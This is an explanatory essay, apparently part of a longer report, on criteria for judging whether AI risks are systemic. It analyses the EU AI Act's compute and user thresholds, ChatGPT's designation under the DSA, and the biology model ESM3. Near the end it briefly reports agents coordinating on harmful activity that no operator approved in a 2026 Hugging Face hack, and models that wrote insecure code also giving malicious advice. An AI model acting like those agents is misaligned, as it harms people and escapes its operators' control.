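# Criteria for deciding whether an AI risk is systemic: interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity

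## What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure disrupts a whole system, such as a market or a set of public services, and not only the part where the failure began. The term comes from banking, where economists used it for the danger that one bank's collapse would bring down others. Lawmakers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose most capable models pose "systemic risk", so applying the Act requires deciding which models do. Interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity are three candidate criteria for that decision.

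An invented example illustrates the three criteria. Suppose an AI tool mistakes micrograms for milligrams and recommends a thousand times the right dose of a drug. In one version, the tool runs on a single hospital's own computers and a pharmacist reads each recommendation. The mistake could still kill someone, but nothing outside the hospital uses the tool's output, and the staff can switch it off the afternoon they notice. In the other version, the same mistake is in a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Thousands of products use it, including pharmacy apps, programs that summarise medical records and software that orders stock for drug wholesalers.

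The clearest difference is interconnectivity, meaning how many links a system has to other systems, how strong those links are, and how much depends on them. The hospital tool has almost no outside links, while the model has thousands, and some of the businesses linked to it have no substitute ready.

Complexity here means that interactions between parts make effects non-linear (out of proportion to their cause) and hard to predict from the parts alone. The wholesalers' software might count the inflated doses as a jump in demand and buy up the drug. Hospitals that have never used the model would then run short and order extra to be safe, and the software would count those orders as still more demand. Nobody who studied only the mistake about units would have predicted a shortage. The ordering software would have done its job correctly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers,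 notes that systemic risks can come from the way AI systems interact with each other and with markets or institutions, even when each system works as designed.

Time sensitivity compares how fast harm spreads with the time people need to detect and stop it. Automated orders go out in seconds, while the model's provider might need days to trace complaints about a dozen products back to one mistake. Slow harm can also meet this criterion if detecting and stopping it takes even longer, whereas a test of speed alone would exclude it. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) count both a sudden blackout in an AI-run power grid and the gradual growth of political polarisation on social media as systemic.

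### Large risks, repeated risks and "high-risk" AI

A risk can be very large without being systemic. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, warned against applying the term after the fact to any big financial failure. For example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default in 1998, and its dealings with other institutions were so extensive that the US Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of its debts. Amaranth, another hedge fund, failed with little wider effect because its losses fell in a fairly small and isolated market. Schwarcz also distinguishes systemic risk from "systematic" risk, the risk of an ordinary market downturn that hurts nearly every investor and cannot be diversified away.

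Many separate harms do not add up to a systemic one. If a hundred hospitals each buy a different faulty tool and the tools fail at different times, the total harm may be dreadful, but each hospital can send patients to its neighbours. If all the tools fail on the same morning because they share a model, the neighbours cannot help. Engineers call this correlated failure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the same idea by including, among its criteria, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms.

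The AI Act's "high-risk" category differs from systemic risk, though the two are easy to confuse. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act never defines high risk as a concept. Instead, it identifies high-risk AI by function and use: safety components, products under certain EU safety laws, and uses in listed sensitive sectors. Classification therefore depends largely on "intended purpose", which *Article 3* of the Act defines as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The hospital's dosing tool would very likely be high-risk under this approach, but it is not systemic under any definition below. The general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so this approach barely applies to it.

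Carey finds a gap between the two categories. The law recognises systemic risk in the model, but the harm occurs in the products, which may escape serious oversight if they are not on the high-risk list. The wholesalers' ordering software might well be such a product. Drawing on research into networks that depend on other networks, Shur-Ofry raises a more basic doubt in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy* about whether regulators can sort AI risk by area of use at all, since a failure in a routine area can spread to a sensitive one.

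### Four definitions and what each requires

In one of the most quoted definitions in finance, Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. The evidence for it is that most or all of the parts move together. The definition leaves open how the breakdown comes about. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta called this probably the best definition so far but found the word "breakdown" quite vague, and asked whether anyone could tell if the 2007 run on the British bank Northern Rock had carried such a risk. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty deciding, for example, whether a week in which pharmacists check every prescription by hand is a breakdown.

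Kaufman and Scott distinguish three kinds of systemic risk that people had been confusing. A "big shock" hits most of the economy at once. In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B defaults on Bank C. In a "common shock", one bank's failure leads investors to pull their money out of other banks with similar exposures, including sound ones. AI has rough counterparts to the last two. A mistake can pass from a model into a product and then into another firm's records, or a fault in one model can lead customers to abandon every model that resembles it.

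Chain reactions and common shocks both require a real or perceived connection between the parties, and both spread quickly. Kaufman and Scott add that the faster a shock travels, the harder it is to build protection once it has started, and the more protection has to be in place beforehand. These points are about banks, but they make up most of the case for using interconnectivity and time sensitivity as criteria.

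Counting links is not enough to judge whether a risk is systemic, because it also matters whether the loss passing through a link is bigger than the next party can absorb. When the Continental Illinois Bank failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The US government protected all the creditors, so none lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss, 27 of these banks would have become insolvent. The rest had kept their exposure small relative to their capital.

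Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with the second definition, which describes systemic risk as the probability of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The wording is Kaufman's, from the 1990s, and Schwarcz quotes it as one of several definitions that differ on what starts the chain and what it leads to. Schwarcz's own definition requires a shock to set off a chain of failures, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, that makes capital more expensive or scarcer. This is stricter, since a chain of losses does not count if businesses can still borrow as before. Applied to AI, this definition would require a regulator to name what society stands to lose, such as the supply of a medicine, and then show that the chain leads to that loss.

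EU financial law sets a lower threshold for systemic risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. Since a 2019 amendment, it has defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy, whether of the EU or of one or more member states. The disruption need not amount to a breakdown, and the definition does not mention a chain of events. It also says that every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". Systemic importance is therefore a matter of degree, whereas the AI Act, as Carey notes, sorts general-purpose models into two categories.

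Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and amendments to the article in 2026 did not change the definition. Each phrase of the definition helps determine which risks count as systemic.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The preceding point of the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. (The main practical proxy is the amount of computing used in training, covered in the next section.) This requirement rightly excludes the hospital tool, but it also seems to exclude an older or weaker general-purpose model, however many products rely on it. Hacker and colleagues object that many kinds of model can cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output, and that it is unclear why such harms should be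 systemic only when they come from the most advanced ones. The objection looks right, since nothing about the shortage in the dosing example depends on the model being especially capable.

The risk must also be one "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". Article 3 does not define reach, which ordinarily means how many people or businesses use a model, directly or through other products. Reach is the part of the definition closest to interconnectivity, but the two can differ. A model that millions of people use to write birthday messages has far more reach in this sense than one that ten grid operators use, even though much less depends on it.

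The impact may come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, society as a whole, safety, public health or public security. A model with few users can therefore qualify if its likely effects are bad enough. However, the word "foreseeable" is hard to apply to complex systems. The more non-linear a system is, the fewer of its failures anyone can predict, so a provider could argue that the drug shortage was not reasonably foreseeable.

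The definition ends with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use the results. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, criticize the Act's approach for largely ignoring cascading risks, in which one failure causes the next. This criticism is somewhat too harsh, because they quote the definition without its closing phrase. Still, the phrase most naturally describes risk spreading from a model into products, and it is much less clear whether it covers a shortage at a hospital that uses none of those products. Article 3(65) also does not mention how fast harm spreads or how long a response would take.

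### Perrow's two dimensions

The ideas of complexity and time sensitivity were used outside finance well before anyone applied them to AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed them after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. But the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

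From this, Perrow identified two dimensions on which technologies differ, interactive complexity and tight coupling. The MIT paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* restates interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between components that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Feedback loops and parts that serve several functions at once increase it. A tightly coupled process leaves no room for delay. Its steps come in a fixed order, it has little slack, and the only available substitutes are those its designers built in.

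Complexity and coupling vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, or "linear" in Perrow's term, so a failure in one part spreads to others but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts often interact in unexpected ways, but someone can usually find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow held that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, which is why he called them "normal".

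Interactive complexity is close to the complexity criterion. Tight coupling is an earlier idea that matches time sensitivity more loosely, because "coupling" covers both how strongly parts depend on each other and how little time they leave. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US government's health-care quality agency, defines coupling mainly by time. A process is tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once it has started. By that standard, AHRQ counts hospitals as tightly coupled, but not other health-care organisations. So the closed dosing tool may leave very little time for correction on the ward while having no links beyond it, and a high score for time sensitivity alone does not make a risk systemic.

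Perrow's theory has limits as a test. By Perrow's own account, the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not system accidents. Bhopal killed at least 4,000 people. A regulator who looked only for complex, tightly coupled systems would have missed some of the worst industrial accidents of the twentieth century, which is a good reason to use such a test alongside ordinary safety rules and not in place of them. Any score would also need revisiting as systems change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once new rules kept aircraft further apart.

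### Where the three criteria come from

The interconnectivity criterion draws most heavily on network science, the study of how things spread through linked parts. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. They call how closely AI is connected to other systems a central factor in judging the risk, and expect AI in closed environments to pose less severe risks.

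The complexity criterion comes from complexity theory, usually traced to Herbert Simon's 1962 description of a complex system as many parts that "interact in a non-simple way". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) applies the same idea to finance. It describes systemic risk as the risk of a phase transition, a sudden shift, like water freezing, from one equilibrium to a much worse one that self-reinforcing feedback makes hard to leave. The time sensitivity criterion comes most clearly from Perrow and the banking literature. Financial regulation also turned interconnectedness from a metaphor into something supervisors score, as a later section describes.

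No statute appears to use interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity together as its test for systemic risk. The AI Act covers part of interconnectivity but little of the other two. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists types of systemic risk without defining the term. The regulation that established the European Systemic Risk Board does define it, but the definition mentions none of the three criteria.

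The nearest match in the scholarly literature is *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), a guide that builds on Perrow. It rates an AI component from 1 to 5 for coupling, which it describes as a measure of interconnectivity and the strength of the connections, and from 1 to 5 for complexity of interaction, with high scores indicating sudden non-linearities. It also records the time delay between the AI's output and its effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours). The guide therefore covers all three criteria, but it includes others too, such as the maximum possible damage and how easily operators can correct a fault. Its purpose is to help people prevent accidents in a particular deployment, and it sets no threshold above which a legal duty begins.

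Other lists overlap with these three criteria but don't match them exactly. Carey reports that in 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, traced technological systemic risk to growing interconnectivity, the pace of technological change and shifts in the nature of the risk. The second of these concerns how fast technology changes, whereas time sensitivity concerns how fast harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues treat interconnectedness as a form of complexity, omit speed, and list scale, collective harm and irreversibility separately. In finance, ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report by the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, names interconnectedness as a source of systemic risk and says that AI's complexity makes oversight harder. A companion policy note, SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, adds speed to the features of AI that could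 amplify the risk. The individual criteria are thus well established, but the choice of exactly these three is a proposal that needs to be justified.

### What is being assessed

All three criteria describe "a system", and somebody has to say which one. The dosing error looks different from each level.

| What is assessed | Who assesses at this level | How the dosing error appears |
|---|---|---|
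| A model | The AI Act, for systemic risk | One flaw with thousands of products downstream |
| A product | The AI Act, for high-risk uses | A separate, modest fault in each app |
| A service | The Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | A fault whose weight depends on the number of users |
| A company | Bank supervisors, for large banks | One item among everything the provider runs and owes |
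| A whole network | Researchers such as Darius and colleagues | A drug shortage that reaches hospitals with no AI |

Suppose five rival models, trained on similar data, all share the mistake about units. Each provider could show that its model serves only a fifth of the market and that customers have four alternatives. These assessments would all be accurate, but none would show that the alternatives fail too. Hacker and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing risks that arise in a single model, across several models, or when a model becomes part of a platform or a public institution. A law that examines models one at a time can easily address only the first kind.

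Assessing the whole network would catch the shared mistake, but a network has no owner on whom a law can place duties. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that any line between an AI component and its surroundings is partly a matter of judgement, and they advise repeating the analysis with the line drawn in different places.

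## How EU law decides today: computing power, capability and number of users

Two EU laws attach extra duties to systemic risk, and each uses a number to decide who has those duties. The AI Act applies to individual models and uses the amount of computation in their training. The Digital Services Act applies to online services and uses their number of monthly users in the EU. Both numbers are far easier to establish than interconnectivity, complexity or time sensitivity.

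### From training run to legal status

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which experts are to evaluate with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. It also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to these. The words "or an impact" seem to let the Commission designate a model that is not among the most capable.

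Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion of these every second would need about 116 days to reach that total. The article names no benchmark or passing score. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the total includes the computing used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

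Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before the model is finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

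There is little room for such arguments. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a provider contest the presumption on the basis of the model's capabilities, according to a summary by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company could present poor test results for a model trained with a lot of computing power. It is much less clear that it could cite a model's isolation. Suppose it sells a very capable model to a single shipping firm, which keeps the model off every outside network. A failure might not spread beyond that firm, but the reason would be where the model runs rather than its capabilities.

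The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. Six months after a designation, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can try again six months after a refusal. These periods and the two-week deadline are the only time limits in the two articles, and none of them relates to how fast harm spreads.

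Providers of models with this status take on the duties in Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Providers of open-source models also lose an exemption from some paperwork. The detailed assessment of systemic risk comes after the classification, so a provider must usually look for systemic risk because the model took a lot of computing to train.

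The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No list seems to have appeared on the Commission's official pages by December 2026, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models have been classified this way.

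### Why the Act counts arithmetic

Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". That was a fair description when the EU drafted the Act, because much of the progress in AI had come from training larger models on more data. Compute is also more practical than any other candidate because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model yet to test. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (the small pieces of data it trains on), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold.

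The figure also leaves out small developers. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions, and notes that only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk. The figure is a reasonable and simple way to decide which companies should contact the regulator.

But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability after one year, and a thirty-sixth after two. By August 2026, about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to match a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force two years earlier.

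In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models may all still have exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, another developer could match any of them with less than 10^25 FLOP within about fifteen months.

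Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Someone with the company's records can easily check the compute, but outsiders have to guess, and a regulator who relied on their guesses could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Whether a fixed threshold catches too many models or too few depends on what the law is meant to catch. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By that definition, a model that matches the best of 2024 no longer stands out in 2026, and the 10^25 threshold may catch too many models as computing gets cheaper and companies well behind the leaders cross it. The European Commission accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change over time, partly because society may adapt to more advanced ones. But some dangers do not depend on how a model compares with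 others. If a certain level of skill is enough to help somebody make a weapon, it will still be enough after better models come out, and a growing number of models below the threshold will reach that level.

Even a perfectly calibrated compute threshold would leave out much of what makes a risk systemic. A model's training compute is the same on the day of release, when nobody depends on it, as two years later, when thousands of products do. In the dosing example, the figure would not change when drug wholesalers connected the model to their ordering software, even though that step turned a medical error into a shortage. Compute is a reasonable basis for requiring a company to notify the regulator, but it is a poor measure of systemic risk, and improvements in training methods are making it worse.

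### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act when deciding whether to designate a model. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the annex as it stood in May 2026. The July 2026 text of Article 51 still refers to the annex. The table compares each of the annex's criteria with interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity.

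| Annex XIII criterion | Interconnectivity | Complexity | Time sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No | No | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | No | No | No |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | No | No | No |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | No | No | No |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Partly, through tools | No | Partly, through autonomy |
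| (f) Impact on the EU market due to reach | Partly, through business users | No | No |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Partly, through users | No | No |

Four of the seven criteria concern the model itself and how the developer built it. The number of parameters describes the model's size, not its complexity in the sense used here. That complexity comes from interactions between the model and its surroundings, and even a small model can produce many of them in a badly designed market.

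Criterion (f) comes closest to measuring interconnectivity. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only impact, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model with 10,000 business users does not automatically have systemic risk.

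The count gives every business the same weight. Ten thousand florists who use a model to write product descriptions would meet the threshold, while forty drug wholesalers who let the model place their orders would fall far short. The words "made available to" also cause difficulty, because a business may have registered with a provider and never used the model. Still, a provider can check its customer records to see whether it has reached 10,000, and this is the annex's most definite measure of a model's place in the economy.

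Criterion (e) is much vaguer. It covers how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and "the tools it has access to". Tools link a model to other systems. A model that can only produce text needs a person to act on its advice, whereas a model with access to an ordering system can buy ten thousand boxes of a drug. Autonomy affects how much time people have to intervene, because a model that completes many steps alone gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake. The annex, however, treats tool access and autonomy as aspects of capability and provides no unit or threshold for either. It also does not distinguish a tool that searches a recipe collection from one that controls a power station.

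The annex partly answers an objection from the previous section. Hacker and colleagues criticised the Act for limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models, and the definition in Article 3(65) supports their reading. But Recital 111 says a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Together with the mention of impact in Article 51, this gives the Commission an argument for designating an older model that many businesses use. A provider could reply that a recital cannot override the definition, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Until a court settles the point, the Commission would take a legal risk by designating a model on reach alone.

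### How to count a model's users

The AI Act does not define reach, so the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of how to measure it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers whose software sends requests to the model, but not people who read an article without knowing that a model wrote it.

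They leave out indirect exposure because including it could put nearly every internet user within reach of the major models, making the number useless to a regulator. This is a good argument against counting everyone a model affects, but a weaker one against considering indirect effects at all. A regulator could assess how much a few important services depend on a model without counting every person downstream.

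The definition suits bias, the danger the study examines. A model might lean towards one side of a political question, reinforce stereotypes, favour American cultural norms, or repeat a false claim about the climate. Each conversation has little effect, but millions of them could gradually change what a society believes, even if the model is not highly capable. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but that harms from reach are almost certainly occurring already.

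That judgement holds for bias but is harder to accept for other failures. For example, a wrong unit of measurement in a widely used model could injure people in many places on the same day. The study excludes models in critical settings such as health care, infrastructure and finance, on the ground that where and for what people use a model is a separate conception of reach. A test of interconnectivity would also need that conception.

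To choose a measure, the researchers compared the strengths and weaknesses of several candidates. They did not collect usage data. They rejected public signs of popularity such as downloads, search volume and news coverage, which reveal little about how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. They rejected surveys too, because few people know which version of a model they are talking to. That left figures from the companies that give people access to models, which may not be the companies that developed them. For each model, a company would report three counts every month:

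- registered users of a website or app who sent the model more than N requests
- unique internet addresses that sent more than N requests, where users need not register
- users who sent more than N requests through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which other software uses a model

N should be higher than one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would add up the figures from all companies that offer the same model and compare the total with a threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect that only companies with thousands of users or more would need to report, perhaps hundreds in total. They suggest that reach might become relevant once a model has millions of users. They set no exact figures because nobody yet knows how users are distributed, so they propose starting the reporting several months before the thresholds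 take effect.

API users are the hardest to count because one may be a student with a short program and another a company whose app serves a million people. Under the proposal, the company would report its app's users, which would correct the undercount but lead to some double counting that the researchers consider negligible. The correction works only if people are using the model through the API user's software. If a wholesaler's software sends stock figures to a model and places orders based on the reply, this adds one user, or none if the wholesaler buys the software from a firm already counted as a user.

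Frequent releases would cause another problem, because the AI Act regulates models and the study therefore counts users of each model separately. Its example of a model is one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a provider replaced its model every two months, the user count would restart from zero each time unless the regulator treated successive versions as one model. The study also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports. But it does show that direct users can be counted with records that most providers probably already keep.

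### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act already uses a count like this, but for services rather than models. The Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

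OpenAI's figure for monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature rose from 11.2 million in October 2024 to 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The next figure was 120.4 million. When Jahangir (2025) reported it that October in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the Commission was still considering whether the DSA covered ChatGPT.

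Chatbots were difficult to categorise because the Digital Services Act predates their spread and allows a service to be designated only if it is a platform or a search engine. The Act describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results "in any format". *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that a written answer counts as a format, so a chatbot that searches the web qualifies as a search engine even if it never shows a list of links. The essay noted that no court had yet ruled on the question.

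The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to its notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet the additional obligations. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks related to illegal content, minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* that OpenAI must do this every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

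Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the 159.1 million users at the time of the decision were users of search only, a fraction of all the people in the EU who use ChatGPT. Many conversations involve no web search. However, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. The choice of what to assess, which looked theoretical in the previous section, here determines whether the most popular part of the product falls under the law.

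A user count does not depend on how a company trained its model, so better training methods cannot make it obsolete, and it still applies to the service when OpenAI replaces the model. But a user threshold treats all services above it alike, however many users they have, and does the same for those below it. The gaming platform Roblox, with 46.6 million users, received the same category of duties as ChatGPT search on the same day, but would have received none of them with two million fewer users. ChatGPT search had more than three times as many users as Roblox, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* later put the figure at 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

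The count also leaves out most of what a test of interconnectivity would include. If a pharmacy app gets its answers from an OpenAI model through an API, its customers do not become users of ChatGPT search. The dosing error could spread to every product in the example without increasing the count. The risks in the Commission's notice mostly concern what people see and do on a service, with little about what would happen to businesses that rely on a model if it failed.

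The process was also slow. The January 2027 deadline falls about fifteen months after the October 2025 figure, and the reported number of users grew by more than half in the first eleven of those months. That delay may be tolerable for gradual harms such as a shift in political opinion, but a test meant to catch fast-moving failures would have to work sooner, probably before a service became popular.

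### ESM3, a small model with a large possible harm

The biology model ESM3 raises the opposite problem, since it is far less popular than ChatGPT and falls well short of the compute threshold. It learned from protein data much as language models learn from text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins for medicines. The worry is that somebody could also use it to help design a biological weapon.

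In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. Modest help at several steps can greatly increase the overall chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven independent steps, and so about a 0.8% chance overall. If a tool raises the chance to 75% at four of the steps, the overall chance becomes about 4%, roughly five times as high.

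Researchers disagree about how much help ESM3 gives. Qureshi and colleagues base their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and they acknowledge that getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Their case for designation therefore amounts to a modest demand that the provider investigate the risk.

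Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines indicate that a general-purpose model should have used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and be able to generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

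Qureshi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly under the Act, which is binding, unlike the guidelines. The Act requires "significant generality" without specifying that this must involve human language, and one of its recitals treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output that the Commission should consider. On their reading, the Commission could accept ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51 despite its low compute. They would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well.

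The reference to biological sequences is their best textual evidence, but it is not conclusive. The annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so its drafters may have been thinking of a language model that can also handle genetic data. The broader reading would also need a limit, because if performing many tasks within one science were enough to make a model general-purpose, a weather model that predicts rain, wind and floods might qualify too.

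The paper's compute figure needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, to the smallest version of ESM3. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Their argument focuses on the smallest version, which anyone can download. That version probably falls below even the guidelines' 10^23 mark, which weakens their claim that only the language requirement excludes it. The lower figure also makes ESM3 a better example of what a compute threshold can miss.

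The criteria of interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity would not clearly cover ESM3 either. Few essential services depend on it, and an outage would inconvenience some laboratories. The spread and non-linear effects would come later, if someone used the model's output to cause an epidemic. ESM3 would therefore score low if a regulator assessed only the model's own links, but very high if the assessment included everything that might follow from its misuse. Designation would in any case come late for the smallest version, because the usual precaution is to restrict who can use a model, and the provider cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

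## Interconnectivity: counting and weighing a system's links

Before scoring interconnectivity, a regulator has to decide what counts as a link. The products that companies build on a model are obvious links, but AI systems also connect to the world in at least four other ways, some of which produce no contract or invoice.

### Five kinds of link

Products built on a model can inherit its faults, as in the dosing example. Kolt and colleagues point out that a weakness to a particular kind of attack can spread the same way. An inherited fault may look different in each product. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, so a problem that a software firm notices could matter to a health app.

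Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are also linked to whatever their tools can reach. Permissions matter more here than the number of tools. If an agent can make payments, a spending limit or a requirement that a person approve each payment weakens the link without removing it.

Agents also send messages to other agents, including those run by other companies. These links can form and disappear within one task, so a list of them goes out of date almost immediately. In a hypothetical scenario from Darius and colleagues, agents that trade electricity on a smart grid start to herd, and the market becomes volatile. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite a real case, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated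 on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

Shared suppliers link firms that have never dealt with each other. Two banks may rent computing power from the same cloud company or buy fraud detection from vendors that use the same model. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, included a case study of the AI supply chain in its advice on monitoring AI because financial institutions rely on a few critical providers.

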